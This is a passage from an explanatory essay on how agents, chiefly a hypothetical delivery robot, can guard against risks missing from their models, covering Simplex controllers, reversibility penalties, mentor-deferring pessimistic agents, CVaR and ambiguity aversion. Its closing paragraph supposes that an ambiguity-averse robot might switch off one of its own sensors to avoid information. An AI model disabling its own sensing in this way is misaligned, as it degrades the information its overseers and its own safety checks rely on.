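One common reply is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good or the bad effects are larger is different from knowing that they are equal. If someone discovers a new way for a strategy to backfire, that should change their view of the effects they still haven't discovered, so they can no longer assume that those effects cancel out. This seems correct, but it shows only that the effects need not cancel exactly. A critic can still hold that they are small enough to ignore. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill take a similar view of imprecise probabilities. They doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work to reduce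 AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this understates how often such work could backfire.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* considers the pragmatic reply that, if the argument is right, people have no reason to choose one action over another, so they lose nothing by assuming that it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that they do have other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, which could guide them if impartial reasoning fails. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that he has mistaken a hard question for an unanswerable one. The claim that no amount of investigation could lead to a reasonable view of the far future is much stronger than the claim that people find it difficult to judge.

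The Forum's August 2026 competition for critiques drew 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett report in *Results* (2026) that Elliott Thornley won with an essay that challenges the argument by introducing third actions and mixed actions. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, decided not to award a further prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. DiGiovanni says he is relatively confused about the first premise and about whether people should go with a best guess when they lack precise numbers, and he expects the most useful criticism to address these points.

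For an agent with local goals, the most relevant objection is one DiGiovanni attributes to Ngo, that people are also unaware of many things in everyday decisions, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about those. DiGiovanni replies that a comparison between options fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Everyday comparisons usually don't depend on such choices, because people understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar cases. A robot that has made thousands of trips on an unchanged site has such a record. On its first day at a new site, its choice of route could depend on whether a barrier nobody has told it about stops more or less than 0.5% of trips.

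## The view that safety must come from safeguards outside the model

Suppose the robot can drive along the left or the right side of the short route, and a barrier it has no concept of will come down on the left. The slip rate is the same on both sides, so the robot's model predicts the same outcomes for each. Expected utility, max-min and the misspecification rule compare plans only by those outcomes, so all three score the two sides equally, whatever the value of λ. Extra caution might keep the robot off the short route altogether, but if the barrier were on the long route, the same caution would send the robot under it.

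Many engineers and AI researchers conclude that protection against unmodelled risks must come from the agent's design. They add safeguards that can prevent a harm without predicting it, such as a backup method for the same job, a simple controller that can take over, a preference for actions the agent can undo, or a person the agent can ask.

### Why the best plan leaves no margin

Dietterich's point that the best plan tends to lie at the edge of what the model allows is easiest to see in linear programming, a standard planning method in which the goal and the limits are all straight-line formulas. Suppose a large parcel earns the robot 3 and uses two units of battery, while a small one earns 2 and uses one unit. The battery holds 20 units, and a shift has time for 12 trips. If a plan leaves enough battery and time for another parcel, the robot could earn more by carrying it, so the best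 plan must reach at least one limit. In this case, the best plan is to carry eight large parcels and four small ones, which earns 32 and uses all 20 units and all 12 trips.

If the battery really holds 19 units, the robot will stop before it delivers its last parcel. Seven large parcels and five small ones would have earned 31 and left one unit spare. A plan with no margin fails after any error in the wrong direction, even if the model is as accurate at the machine's limits as it is elsewhere. Models may well be least accurate there, since engineers usually have the least experience of a machine at its limits.

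A designer who distrusts the battery figure can hold back a unit, but the barrier has no figure to add a margin to.

### Lessons from biology

Dietterich finds another approach in biology. An organism's model of its surroundings is certainly incomplete and may be inaccurate, yet it descends from a long line of survivors. Populations contain varied individuals, many organisms have several chemical pathways for making the same vital molecule, and people carry two copies of most genes. Species also spread out, so a single fire or drought can't reach every member.

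A fleet owner could copy the last of these by splitting deliveries between two routes. Suppose unforeseen trouble blocks each route on 10% of days, independently of the other. If the whole fleet uses one route, all deliveries stop on 10% of days. If the fleet splits evenly, all deliveries stop on 1% of days, and half of them stop on another 18%. The average loss is the same, but a total loss is much rarer, and the owner doesn't need to predict the trouble.

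The comparison with evolution has limits. Natural selection produces robust organisms by killing the others, and an owner with ten robots can't accept such losses. Selection also prepares the survivors only for threats like those their ancestors faced.

### Backup methods

Redundancy also works inside a single agent. Dietterich quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that people usually know several ways to do something, "so that if one of them fails, there's always another". His main example is SATzilla, a program from 2008 for satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of values can make a set of logical conditions true. It combines several existing solvers:

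1. It runs one solver for five seconds, which is enough for 40–45% of the problems.
2. It runs a very different solver for two seconds, which solves another 5–14%.
3. If both fail, it measures 48 features of the problem, such as the number of variables.
4. A trained classifier uses those features to choose one of seven solvers for the remaining time.

On a set of 1,490 problems, with 20 minutes for each, SATzilla solved 92%. The best single solver managed 80%.

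When SATzilla chooses a bad solver, it loses only time, because a solver can check whether a solution is correct. The robot can't test a route's safety as easily, so its backup methods must work before it reaches the danger, and each must be able to stop the robot. For example, if the robot has a camera and a laser scanner, the scanner can detect something solid ahead even if the camera's software has no category for barriers.

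Dietterich would also like AI systems to have several ways of understanding the same thing. In Minsky's example, a child can understand a toy arch as two upright blocks with a third across the top, or as something that makes the child change hands while pushing a toy car through. A robot might recognise a barrier by its stripes or by the fact that nothing gets past it. Dietterich also recommends adding knowledge to the model, but warns that each addition may introduce an error that spreads to other conclusions.

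### A simple controller that can take over

Control engineers have a more exact form of backup called the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It lets a machine use a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, by pairing it with a simple one:

1. Engineers define the states that the machine must never enter, such as contact with an obstacle.
2. They design a simple controller and prove that it can keep the machine out of those states if it starts from anywhere in a certain region. States in this region are called recoverable.
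3. In each control cycle, the complex controller proposes a command.
4. A switch calculates where that command would leave the machine at the end of the cycle. If the resulting state is recoverable, the command goes ahead.
5. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over while the machine can still recover.

The proof holds whatever the complex controller does, so it covers bugs and mistaken plans alike.

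Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second, so it needs 2 metres to stop. Its control cycle lasts a tenth of a second, in which it travels 20 centimetres. The laser detects something solid 2.5 metres ahead. One more cycle at full speed would leave 2.3 metres and another would leave 2.1, so the switch allows both. A third would leave 1.9 metres, which is too little, so the switch applies the brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres short of the object. The calculation does not depend on what the object is or on the planner's value for the crossing, which may still be 10.

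### Actions the agent can undo

An agent that may be wrong about its surroundings can also prefer actions it can reverse. Relative reachability, for example, is a method that compares the states the agent could still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing, and penalises the loss. Suppose the short route includes a kerb that the robot can drive down but not up, and driving down it would cut the number of places the robot can reach from 200 to 150, a loss of a quarter. If the designer sets the penalty at 40 times the share lost, the penalty is 10. This lowers the short route's value from 5 to −5, so the robot takes the long route.

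The agent may have to learn which actions are irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a proposal for learning this from the order of events. If the top of the kerb always comes before the bottom in the robot's records, the robot can infer that there is no way back up. The proposal has no formal guarantee of good performance. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to call for help if they entered one, such as when a robot arm had pushed an object off a table. Their algorithm needed less practice and fewer human interventions than existing methods.

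Reversibility is an imperfect stand-in for safety. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, prefers the term "irreparable" errors, because people can repair some damage they can't reverse. A rule against everything irreversible would also discourage harmless actions. And a robot with no concept of a barrier will misjudge what is reversible, because it will predict that it can always back out from under one.

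### Side effects that the model leaves out

A delivery robot can do harm even when its plan succeeds. It might drive through a puddle on every trip and soak people walking past, while its model records only successful deliveries. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) studies such harms, which arise because an agent's model leaves out parts of its environment.

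In a related paper from the same year, the three researchers have the agent learn a penalty for side effects after deployment, from human feedback or its own exploration. The task keeps priority, but the designer sets a slack, the most task value the agent may give up to reduce the penalty. Suppose the robot has learned that the short route, worth 5, splashes people and that the long route, worth 4, doesn't. It takes the long route if the slack is at least 1 and otherwise keeps splashing people.

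Their simulations showed that this approach can reduce side effects, and that different kinds of feedback bias what the agent learns in different ways. The same could happen to the robot. If the owner approves or rejects actions chosen at random, the answers cover the site evenly but take up a lot of the owner's time. Corrections cover only what the robot does while someone is watching. A demonstration might show the owner walking around the puddle, but not whether the owner did so to avoid splashing other people or to keep their own shoes dry. If the robot learns about splashing through exploration, it will splash people in the process.

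All of these become less useful if the robot has no variable for water. The owner would reject the short route on wet days and accept it on dry ones, so the robot would receive contradictory answers about what it treats as the same state.

### The pessimistic agent

An agent that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that can let a mentor choose its next action. The mentor may be a person or a policy that designers already know to be safe. The agent starts with a probability for each of a vast collection of world-models and for each of many models of the mentor, and updates them by Bayes' rule. At every step, it then does the following:

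1. It ranks the world-models by probability and selects them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a number β, which the designer chooses.
2. It scores each plan by its expected reward under the worst of the selected models, and picks the plan with the highest score.
3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
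4. If the mentor's result beats the agent's own worst-case score by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's best worst-case score is zero.

Suppose the robot has four models of the short route:

| Slip rate | Probability | Running total | Value of the short route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 60% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 90% | 7.5 |
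| 2% | 8% | 98% | 0 |
| 10% | 2% | 100% | −40 |

At β = 0.8 the robot selects the top two models. The short route's worst value is 5, so the robot prefers it to the long route, which is worth 4. At β = 0.95 it selects three models, the short route's worst value falls to 0, and the robot plans to take the long route. If it then draws the 1% model and a mentor who would take the short route, the mentor would earn 5, which is 1 more than the value of the robot's plan. The robot therefore defers if the random amount is less than 1. (The theory restricts rewards to between 0 and 1, but the procedure is the same.) Plain max-min would always use the 10% model, while this agent drops models as evidence against them accumulates.

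Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor, as in an example where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 1/2. The mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, but the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time at any setting of β.

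Their main safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before and that a computer could recognise from the agent's history within certain limits of time and memory. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to define E or even think of it. They only need a limit on how hard it would be to compute whether E has occurred.

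The proof gives the true world a twin. For the robot, let E be driving under a descending barrier. In the twin world everything goes exactly as in the true one until E happens, after which every reward is zero. Until then both models predict the same observations, so no amount of uneventful driving can lower the twin's probability relative to the true model's. If β is high enough, the twin always stays among the selected models. Any plan that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan scores zero, defers to the mentor. The proof also gives a limit:

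chance that the agent ever causes E first ≤ (1 − β) / (starting probability of the twin)

If the twin starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires a β of 0.99999999. Training under the mentor's control can help, because it lets the true model and its twin gain probability before the agent acts alone. If training raises the twin's probability to one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 is enough.

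These settings would make the agent reluctant to do anything new, because harmless new actions, such as delivering to a new door, also have twins. In a forum post, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) wrote that he didn't know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that made people confident it was safe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the post that the agent might end up always deferring. The theorem also may not cover delayed harm. An action that will probably lead to E much later counts as a separate event, and the theorem doesn't cover that event if it is too hard to compute.

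### Whether the pessimistic agent handles unknown unknowns

Cohen and Hutter's proof relies on the realizability assumption, that the true world is among the agent's models. They argue that the collection of models can be large enough to make this assumption harmless, for example by including every world that a computer program could simulate. An agent with such a collection has a model in which barriers come down, even if no human has labelled it. The agent also doesn't need to know how bad a barrier would be, because the twin supplies the worst possible reward.

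The risks in their title are therefore unknown to the designers, but the agent does model them. That is still a considerable achievement, since the designers' ignorance usually leaves a gap in an agent's model. However, nobody can run the agent with such a large collection of models. Cohen and Hutter say that it is practical only when the models are very simple, but a robot with four slip rates has no twin for the barrier. They hope that approximations will preserve the results. michaelcohen suggests using an adversary to look for a simple model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look foolish.

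### Learning with few questions

Benjamin Plaut and colleagues at Berkeley avoid using the huge collection of world-models by letting the agent judge whether a situation is familiar. An agent needs some outside help or prior knowledge, because if one untried action leads to lasting success and another to lasting disaster, an agent that can learn only by trying them has to guess.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell treat each reward as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the rewards is the chance of avoiding it altogether. They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. Using the mentor's advice for situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

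They first prove that these assumptions aren't enough. Suppose possible situations lie along a line with 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which averages 1 in 40,000 and never exceeds 1 in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the robot predict the safe action in the next. If the robot acts a million times but asks the mentor only 1,000 questions, it never asks about at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrongly in those sections about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would never fail.

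This result requires a mentor whose choices follow no learnable pattern. If the choices are learnable, in a technical sense standard in learning theory, a simple algorithm succeeds. The agent learns to predict the mentor's action. Before acting on a prediction, it measures the distance to the nearest past situation in which the mentor recommended that action, and asks the mentor for help if the distance is too great. The agent makes few mistakes because it learns, and asking for help limits the harm each one can do. As the number of steps grows, the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, falls to zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

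The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a world where its actions have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and is never reset. Over time, its average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help less often.

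They may become rarer very slowly. The limit on the number of requests after T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, this gives:

| Quantities needed to describe a situation | Share of steps with a request after a million steps | Steps until one step in ten has a request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
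| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

These are worst-case limits, and Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent data beforehand would improve them considerably. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs to know the set of policies the mentor might follow, observe its situation fully and measure distances perfectly. The last requirement amounts to a perfect anomaly detector, which nobody has. If the robot's description of a situation leaves out barriers, a path that now has a barrier overhead will look the same as it did yesterday, so the robot won't ask the mentor for help.

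Plaut describes an experiment that shows how this can go wrong. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Asking for help at random moments was one of the two best strategies, and more sophisticated tests for unfamiliarity did no better than choosing at random which levels to hand over. Plaut points out that asking at random moments works here partly because running to the wall does no harm. An agent still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin, and it can still call the mentor.

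### When nobody is available to ask

Human help may arrive late or not at all, so Plaut also wants agents to have a safe fallback. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that must either follow a policy it has already learned or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the agent abstains, it learns nothing about that loss.

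Liaw and Plaut give their agent the distance between each situation and the ones it trained on, and assume that rewards change gradually with that distance. The agent divides nearby situations into small groups and follows its policy in each group until evidence shows that this is harmful. Beyond a certain distance, it always abstains. This limit can be larger if the agent will operate for longer. If situations arrive at random from a fixed source, the average reward approaches the best possible. But Liaw and Plaut also prove that no method can guarantee this if every situation is extremely unfamiliar, because the agent then has nowhere safe to experiment.

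Language models can use a fallback too. Plaut reports a test of 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools such as web browsers. When the instructions told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, their average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. No comparison group received just a general warning to be careful, so the option of quitting may not explain all of the improvement.

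### Organisations that expect surprises

A request for help is useful only if someone competent answers it. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, therefore looks at the people around the machine. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, other researchers studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids that had managed to avoid them. They found five habits in these "high-reliability organizations":

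- They assume that there are ways to fail that they haven't seen yet, and they study near misses.
- They employ people with different backgrounds, so that they get more than one interpretation of any event.
- A small group always watches whether the system's behaviour has causes that nobody has accounted for.
- Teams practise improvising responses to surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

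These organisations treat a long period without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. By contrast, a robot that updates a catch-all hypothesis after each ordinary crossing can almost rule out trouble after a hundred crossings. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that such organisations also limit how much they learn by trial and error. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same tradition to AI agents.

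Dietterich wants AI systems to watch for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour and in that of their human colleagues. He also thinks nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it can't be reliable. At 15 events, face recognition helped the South Wales police catch 234 people with outstanding warrants, but it also produced 2,451 false alarms, 91% of all alarms. Officers at a control desk can check each alarm, but an officer with a body camera can't do so while facing someone believed to be armed.

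The evidence for the five habits is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose organisations with good records. Other organisations might have had the same habits and still suffered accidents.

### The safeguard's own model

Every safeguard relies on beliefs about the world, so a critic can say that none is really outside the model. The robot's switch assumes that its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. On a wet path they might slow it by only 0.8. The robot would then need 2.5 metres to stop, and since it starts braking 2.1 metres from the barrier, it would hit the barrier at 0.8 metres per second.

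The switch also relies on a stationary robot being safe, which is false if the robot stops under a raised barrier that is about to come down. Suppose this happens on one stop in a hundred and causes a loss of 500. The average loss from stopping is then 5, but Liaw and Plaut's theorem requires a fallback that never causes a loss. Human mentors can miss dangers too. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches and intervenes may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the same mentor would never have chosen it.

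The objection correctly refutes the strongest version of this view, that safeguards work without any model, but not a weaker version. The switch needs only a few facts, including the robot's speed, the distance to the nearest solid object and the strength of the brakes. Engineers can test those on both wet and dry days, whereas nobody can test everything the planner's model leaves out. The switch can also be right about a barrier when the planner is wrong, because it doesn't use the planner's list of outcomes.

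This benefit depends on the two systems failing at different times. Suppose the planner heads for an obstacle on 2% of trips, and the switch would fail to stop the robot on 1% of trips. If these failures are independent, the robot hits something on 0.02% of trips. But if both systems fail only in fog, because fog impairs both the camera and the laser, the robot could hit something on as many as 1% of trips, fifty times as often. A second laser would help little in fog, but a bumper that cuts the motor on contact would still work.

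## Whether one form of caution protects against all three kinds

A single cautious rule can come close to protecting an agent against both bad luck and wrong numbers in its model, but not against risks missing from the model. A standard way of guarding against bad luck is mathematically the same as guarding against a wrong model, and the economists' rule for an agent that doubts its one model ranks actions exactly as a stronger dislike of risk would. Both rules work by rescaling probabilities already in the model, so neither allows for a barrier to which the model assigns no probability.

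### Averaging the worst cases

Bank regulators and engineers often measure a plan's exposure to bad luck by its conditional value at risk, or CVaR. This is the average result over a chosen share of cases, counted from the worst, such as the worst 5%. When the share is 100%, CVaR equals the expected value, and as the share shrinks, it approaches the worst result the model allows.

On the robot's short route, an ordinary trip is worth 10 and a trip with a slip is worth 10 − 500 = −490. In a typical hundred trips, the worst ten are the one with the slip and nine ordinary ones, so their average is

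(−490 + 9 × 10) / 10 = −40

The long route is worth 4 on every trip, so its CVaR is 4 whatever the share. A robot that judges routes by their worst 10% of trips therefore takes the long one.

The short route would also have an expected value of −40 if the slip rate were 10% instead of 1%. That is no coincidence. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, imagine an adversary who may make any course of events up to η times as likely as the model has it. They prove that a plan's expected value under the most harmful such change equals its CVaR for the worst 1/η of cases. If q is the robot's model and α is the share, then

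CVaR(α) = min EU under p, over every distribution p with p(s) ≤ q(s)/α in every state s

The adversary does the most harm by raising the probability of the worst cases first. With a budget of ten, it can make each of them ten times as likely, so the worst 10% of cases end up with all the probability.

| Worst share of trips | Largest multiplication allowed | Slip rate the adversary picks | Score of the short route |
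|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| 83% | 1.2 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 10% | −40 |
| 1% | 100 | 100% | −490 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | −490 |

The score therefore measures bad luck and also guarantees a minimum value. If the worst third of trips average −5, the route will be worth at least −5 at any slip rate up to 3%. This is why Chow and colleagues recommend CVaR as a single method for agents that face both chance variation and model error.

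The adversary has to spread its budget over the whole trip. Suppose the robot meets ice on 10% of trips and loses its grip on 10% of icy patches, so it again slips on one trip in a hundred. An adversary with a fresh budget of ten at each step could make the robot meet ice and slip on every trip. With one budget of ten for the trip, the product of the two multipliers can't exceed ten, so the slip rate can't exceed 10%. CVaR thus avoids some of the excess caution of the robust planners that assumed ice on both halves of the path.

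Some structural errors need a very large budget, though. Suppose two robots cross the path on the same morning, each with a 1 in 100 chance of slipping. If the model treats the slips as independent, it puts the chance of both robots slipping at 1 in 10,000. If frost always makes them slip together, the true chance is 1 in 100. A budget of ten doesn't cover that hundredfold error, even though the model's slip rate for each robot is exactly right.

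A designer also has to use one number, α, to account for both uncertainty in the slip rate and the owner's tolerance for bad luck. After 20,000 logged trips, the slip rate might be uncertain by only 15%, which calls for an α of about 87%. The owner might still be unable to withstand a run of bad luck and want an α of 10%. The robot will act on whichever value it is given, and nobody could tell from its choice of route which concern that value was meant to address.

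### Whether the agent fears bad luck or a bad model

The same confusion arises with the multiplier rule, in which an imaginary opponent distorts a single model and pays λ for each unit of relative entropy. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, uses a known formula to show that this rule ranks acts exactly as expected utility would if the agent first replaced each utility u by

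−exp(−u/λ)

This curve falls steeply for large losses, and economists have long used curves of this shape to describe people who dislike risk. At λ = 1,000, it turns the long route's 4 into −0.99601. It turns an ordinary short trip into −0.99005 and a slip into −1.63232, which average −0.99647 when the chance of a slip is 1%. The long route is still better, as it was under the multiplier rule, but this calculation includes no opponent and assumes the 1% is exactly right.

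So we can't tell from a robot's choices between the two routes whether it distrusts its model or simply dislikes losses. Telling these apart requires a second gamble with known odds, such as the certified lottery machine. Strzalecki uses two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 balls in unknown proportions. He shows how to calculate λ from the sure amounts that a person would accept in place of a bet on each urn. For example, if a win is worth 100 and a loss 0, an agent that gives each colour in the unknown urn a probability of a half will value a bet on the known urn at 50. It will value a bet on the unknown urn at 48.8 if its λ is 1,000 and at 38 if its λ is 100.

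Relative entropy is the only penalty that hides an agent's doubts so completely. Strzalecki proves that, within a broad family of cautious rules, only the multiplier rule, which uses this penalty, satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle. An agent that used squared differences instead would sometimes violate the principle, and an observer could detect its doubts from those violations.

More data should also affect the two motives for caution differently. If ten thousand further trips show a slip rate of 1%, that is a good reason to stop fearing that the rate is wrong, but not a reason to mind a loss of 500 any less. Lanzani's rule, which raises λ as data support the model, therefore makes sense only if λ represents doubt about the model. A designer who uses a fixed λ or α should record which motive it serves, or a later engineer won't know whether good data justify relaxing it.

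### What multiplication cannot reach

An adversary who multiplies probabilities can affect only events that already have a nonzero probability, as Godbout and Durand (2025) point out in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*. In the table, the short route's score stops falling at −490 because the worst the adversary can arrange is a slip on every trip. Shrinking the share to one trip in a billion wouldn't lower the score further.

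The multiplier rule has the same limit, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event the model gives zero. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues trace this to one of their axioms, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two acts if they are certain to give the same result under every model the agent has stated. Listing the barrier with a probability of zero is therefore no better than leaving it out, and the robot still scores both sides of the path equally at every λ.

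A tiny probability makes an enormous difference. Suppose the barrier is on the robot's list and would cost 5,000 if it came down on the robot. The short route's score depends on the probability as follows:

| Rule | Barrier at zero | Barrier at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5.00 | 4.995 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | −40.00 | −40.05 |
| CVaR, worst one in a million | −490 | −4,990 |
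| Multiplier rule, λ = 1,000 | 3.53 | 3.39 |
| Multiplier rule, λ = 100 | −81 | −3,608 |

At λ = 100, the score would still be −2,918 if the probability were one in a billion. A very cautious robot can thus let a one-in-a-billion danger dominate its assessment of a route while ignoring an identical danger whose probability its designer set to zero. Designers should probably give every danger on the list some small probability. This would help the gambler who dismissed the 00 pocket as impossible, but not the one who had never heard of it and so could not list it.

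Dietterich's address lists four remedies for known unknowns, described as ways of building robustness into an optimiser, and four separate remedies for unknown unknowns. The zero-probability limit gives this division a mathematical basis, although some zero probabilities are only mistakes about things the model does describe.

### Moving probability instead of multiplying it

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that their theorem still holds without the axiom behind the infinite penalty, but the penalty on a distribution that the stated models rule out can then be finite. Wasserstein distances are a well-known family of measures with this property. If probability distributions are pictured as heaps of earth, the distance between two of them is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. Moving earth to an empty spot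 takes no more work than moving it to a heap equally far away.

To use such a measure, the robot's designer has to specify how far apart the possible outcomes are. Suppose a slip is one unit from an ordinary trip and a descending barrier is five units from it. The adversary has a budget of 0.01, enough to move one percentage point of probability by one unit. Using it on slips would raise their rate to 2% and lower the short route's value from 5 to 0. Using it on the barrier would move only 0.2 of a percentage point, but because the barrier causes a loss of 5,000, the value would fall to −5. The adversary therefore picks the barrier, even though its probability in the model was zero.

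The protection also covers more ordinary mistakes. In the robot's model, every slip causes a loss of exactly 500, so a slip that causes a loss of 700 has zero probability, and neither CVaR nor the multiplier rule accounts for it. Under a Wasserstein distance that treats similar losses as close together, 700 is close to 500, so the adversary can raise the loss per slip as well as the rate of slips.

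However, the choice of route now depends heavily on the distances. If a barrier could also come down on the long route, at the same distance of five units, the adversary would lower that route's value from 4 to −6. The short route would again be better by 1, as it was before barriers were considered. Doubling the barrier's distance on the long route would raise that route's value to −1 and reverse the choice. The rule makes the robot account for barriers, but whether it avoids the right route depends on where the designer already believes barriers are likely.

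Measuring the distance between outcomes still requires a list, because the measure only covers outcomes that somebody has described. The designer could try to include everything by listing all possible camera recordings and measuring how much their pixels differ. But footage of a safe crossing and footage of a fatal one might then count as similar, because a thin barrier seen from below changes very few pixels.

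### What people pay to avoid each kind of doubt

A rule can treat bad luck and a bad model alike even if people don't. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, measured how much people would give up to avoid ambiguity, and how much more to avoid misspecification. In the main experiment, 125 students at Bocconi University in Italy bet on the colour of a card. Each student chose red or black and won €20 if the card matched, and nothing otherwise. The card came from a deck drawn from one of these piles:

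- **Compound risk:** half the decks were all black and half all red.
- **Ambiguity:** every deck was all black or all red, but nobody knew how many there were of each.
- **Misspecification:** at least half the decks were all black or all red, in unknown numbers, and the others might have any mixture of the two colours.

The students also saw versions in which the two stated kinds of deck were 25% and 75% black. For each pile, they made twelve choices between the bet and a sure amount from nothing to €20. The point at which a student switched showed how much they valued the bet. A colleague prepared the decks beforehand and stayed out of the room, so that nobody present knew more than the students.

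The bets were worth €10 on average if neither colour was favoured. Compared with compound risk, students gave up an average of 8.4% of that to avoid ambiguity, and a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. The combined figure was 10.5%, less than the sum, because each average excluded a slightly different set of unusable answers. The evidence for the extra dislike of misspecification is weaker than the 5.3% average suggests, because with the 25% and 75% decks the extra amount was only €0.37, which was statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level.

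Two follow-ups make it less likely that the result comes from confusion or from the order of the questions. At a congress in Berlin, 84 risk professionals faced the same bets for €200, with one in ten of them paid. They handled compound risk better than the students did, and they gave up 13.1% to avoid ambiguity and misspecification together. In the online follow-up, 740 people each saw only one of the three kinds of pile, so they couldn't compare them, and they gave up 11.2%.

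An earlier experiment, reported in *Ellsberg re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016), supports the same conclusion. It tested students and also policy makers at the 2015 UN climate conference. A coin toss determined the contents of one urn. For another, participants knew only that one expert thought all the balls were red and a second thought they were all black, much like the robot's two surveyors. Most participants treated the coin-toss urn like a simple fifty-fifty bet but did not treat the experts' urn that way, so difficulty with two-stage probabilities doesn't fully explain their caution.

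These results describe how people choose, and a designer needs a further argument before copying them. In the card experiment, a student who picked a colour by tossing a fair coin would have won with probability one half from any deck, whatever its mixture, so paying a premium to avoid the doubtful decks could not improve anyone's chances. The students also differed from one another, and about 20% chose as expected utility requires. The bets offered only gains, whereas a safety engineer's concerns are closer to losses. When people bet on losses, some experiments find that most prefer the unknown odds.

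The experiment also doesn't test unmodelled risk. Every card was red or black, as the students had been told. A card of a third colour would have been equivalent to the barrier, but only if the students hadn't been told about it, because telling them would have added it to the list of possible outcomes.

### Whether a cautious agent can keep to its plans

Economists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, is rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that it isn't. They use a test from Gilboa and Schmeidler, two of the leading defenders of ambiguity aversion, under which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis of the decision. People who make Ellsberg's choices often pass this test for a single bet, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think they would fail it if they saw what the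 same preferences imply for a sequence of choices.

One example concerns money already spent. It uses Ellsberg's urn, which has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A person can pay a small fee to win a prize if the ball drawn is yellow. Someone then looks at the ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the person bets on red or black for the same prize. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences plans to bet on red if they don't pay the fee, but on black if they do, because "black or yellow" has a known chance of 2/3. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the fee can't be recovered and the yellow prize is worthless, so the remaining choice is the same whether or not the person paid. To follow the original plan, they must still bet on black if they paid and on red if they didn't.

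A max-min agent that decides afresh on learning that the ball isn't yellow will abandon its plan and bet on red, because the chance of red is then at least 1/3 and the chance of black might be zero. If the prize is $90, the original plan had a guaranteed expected value of $60, while the plan the agent will actually follow guarantees only $30. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to $30 not to be told whether the ball is yellow, and a robot with this trait might have a reason to switch off one of its own sensors. An expected-utility maximiser facing the same decision would never pay to avoid free information.

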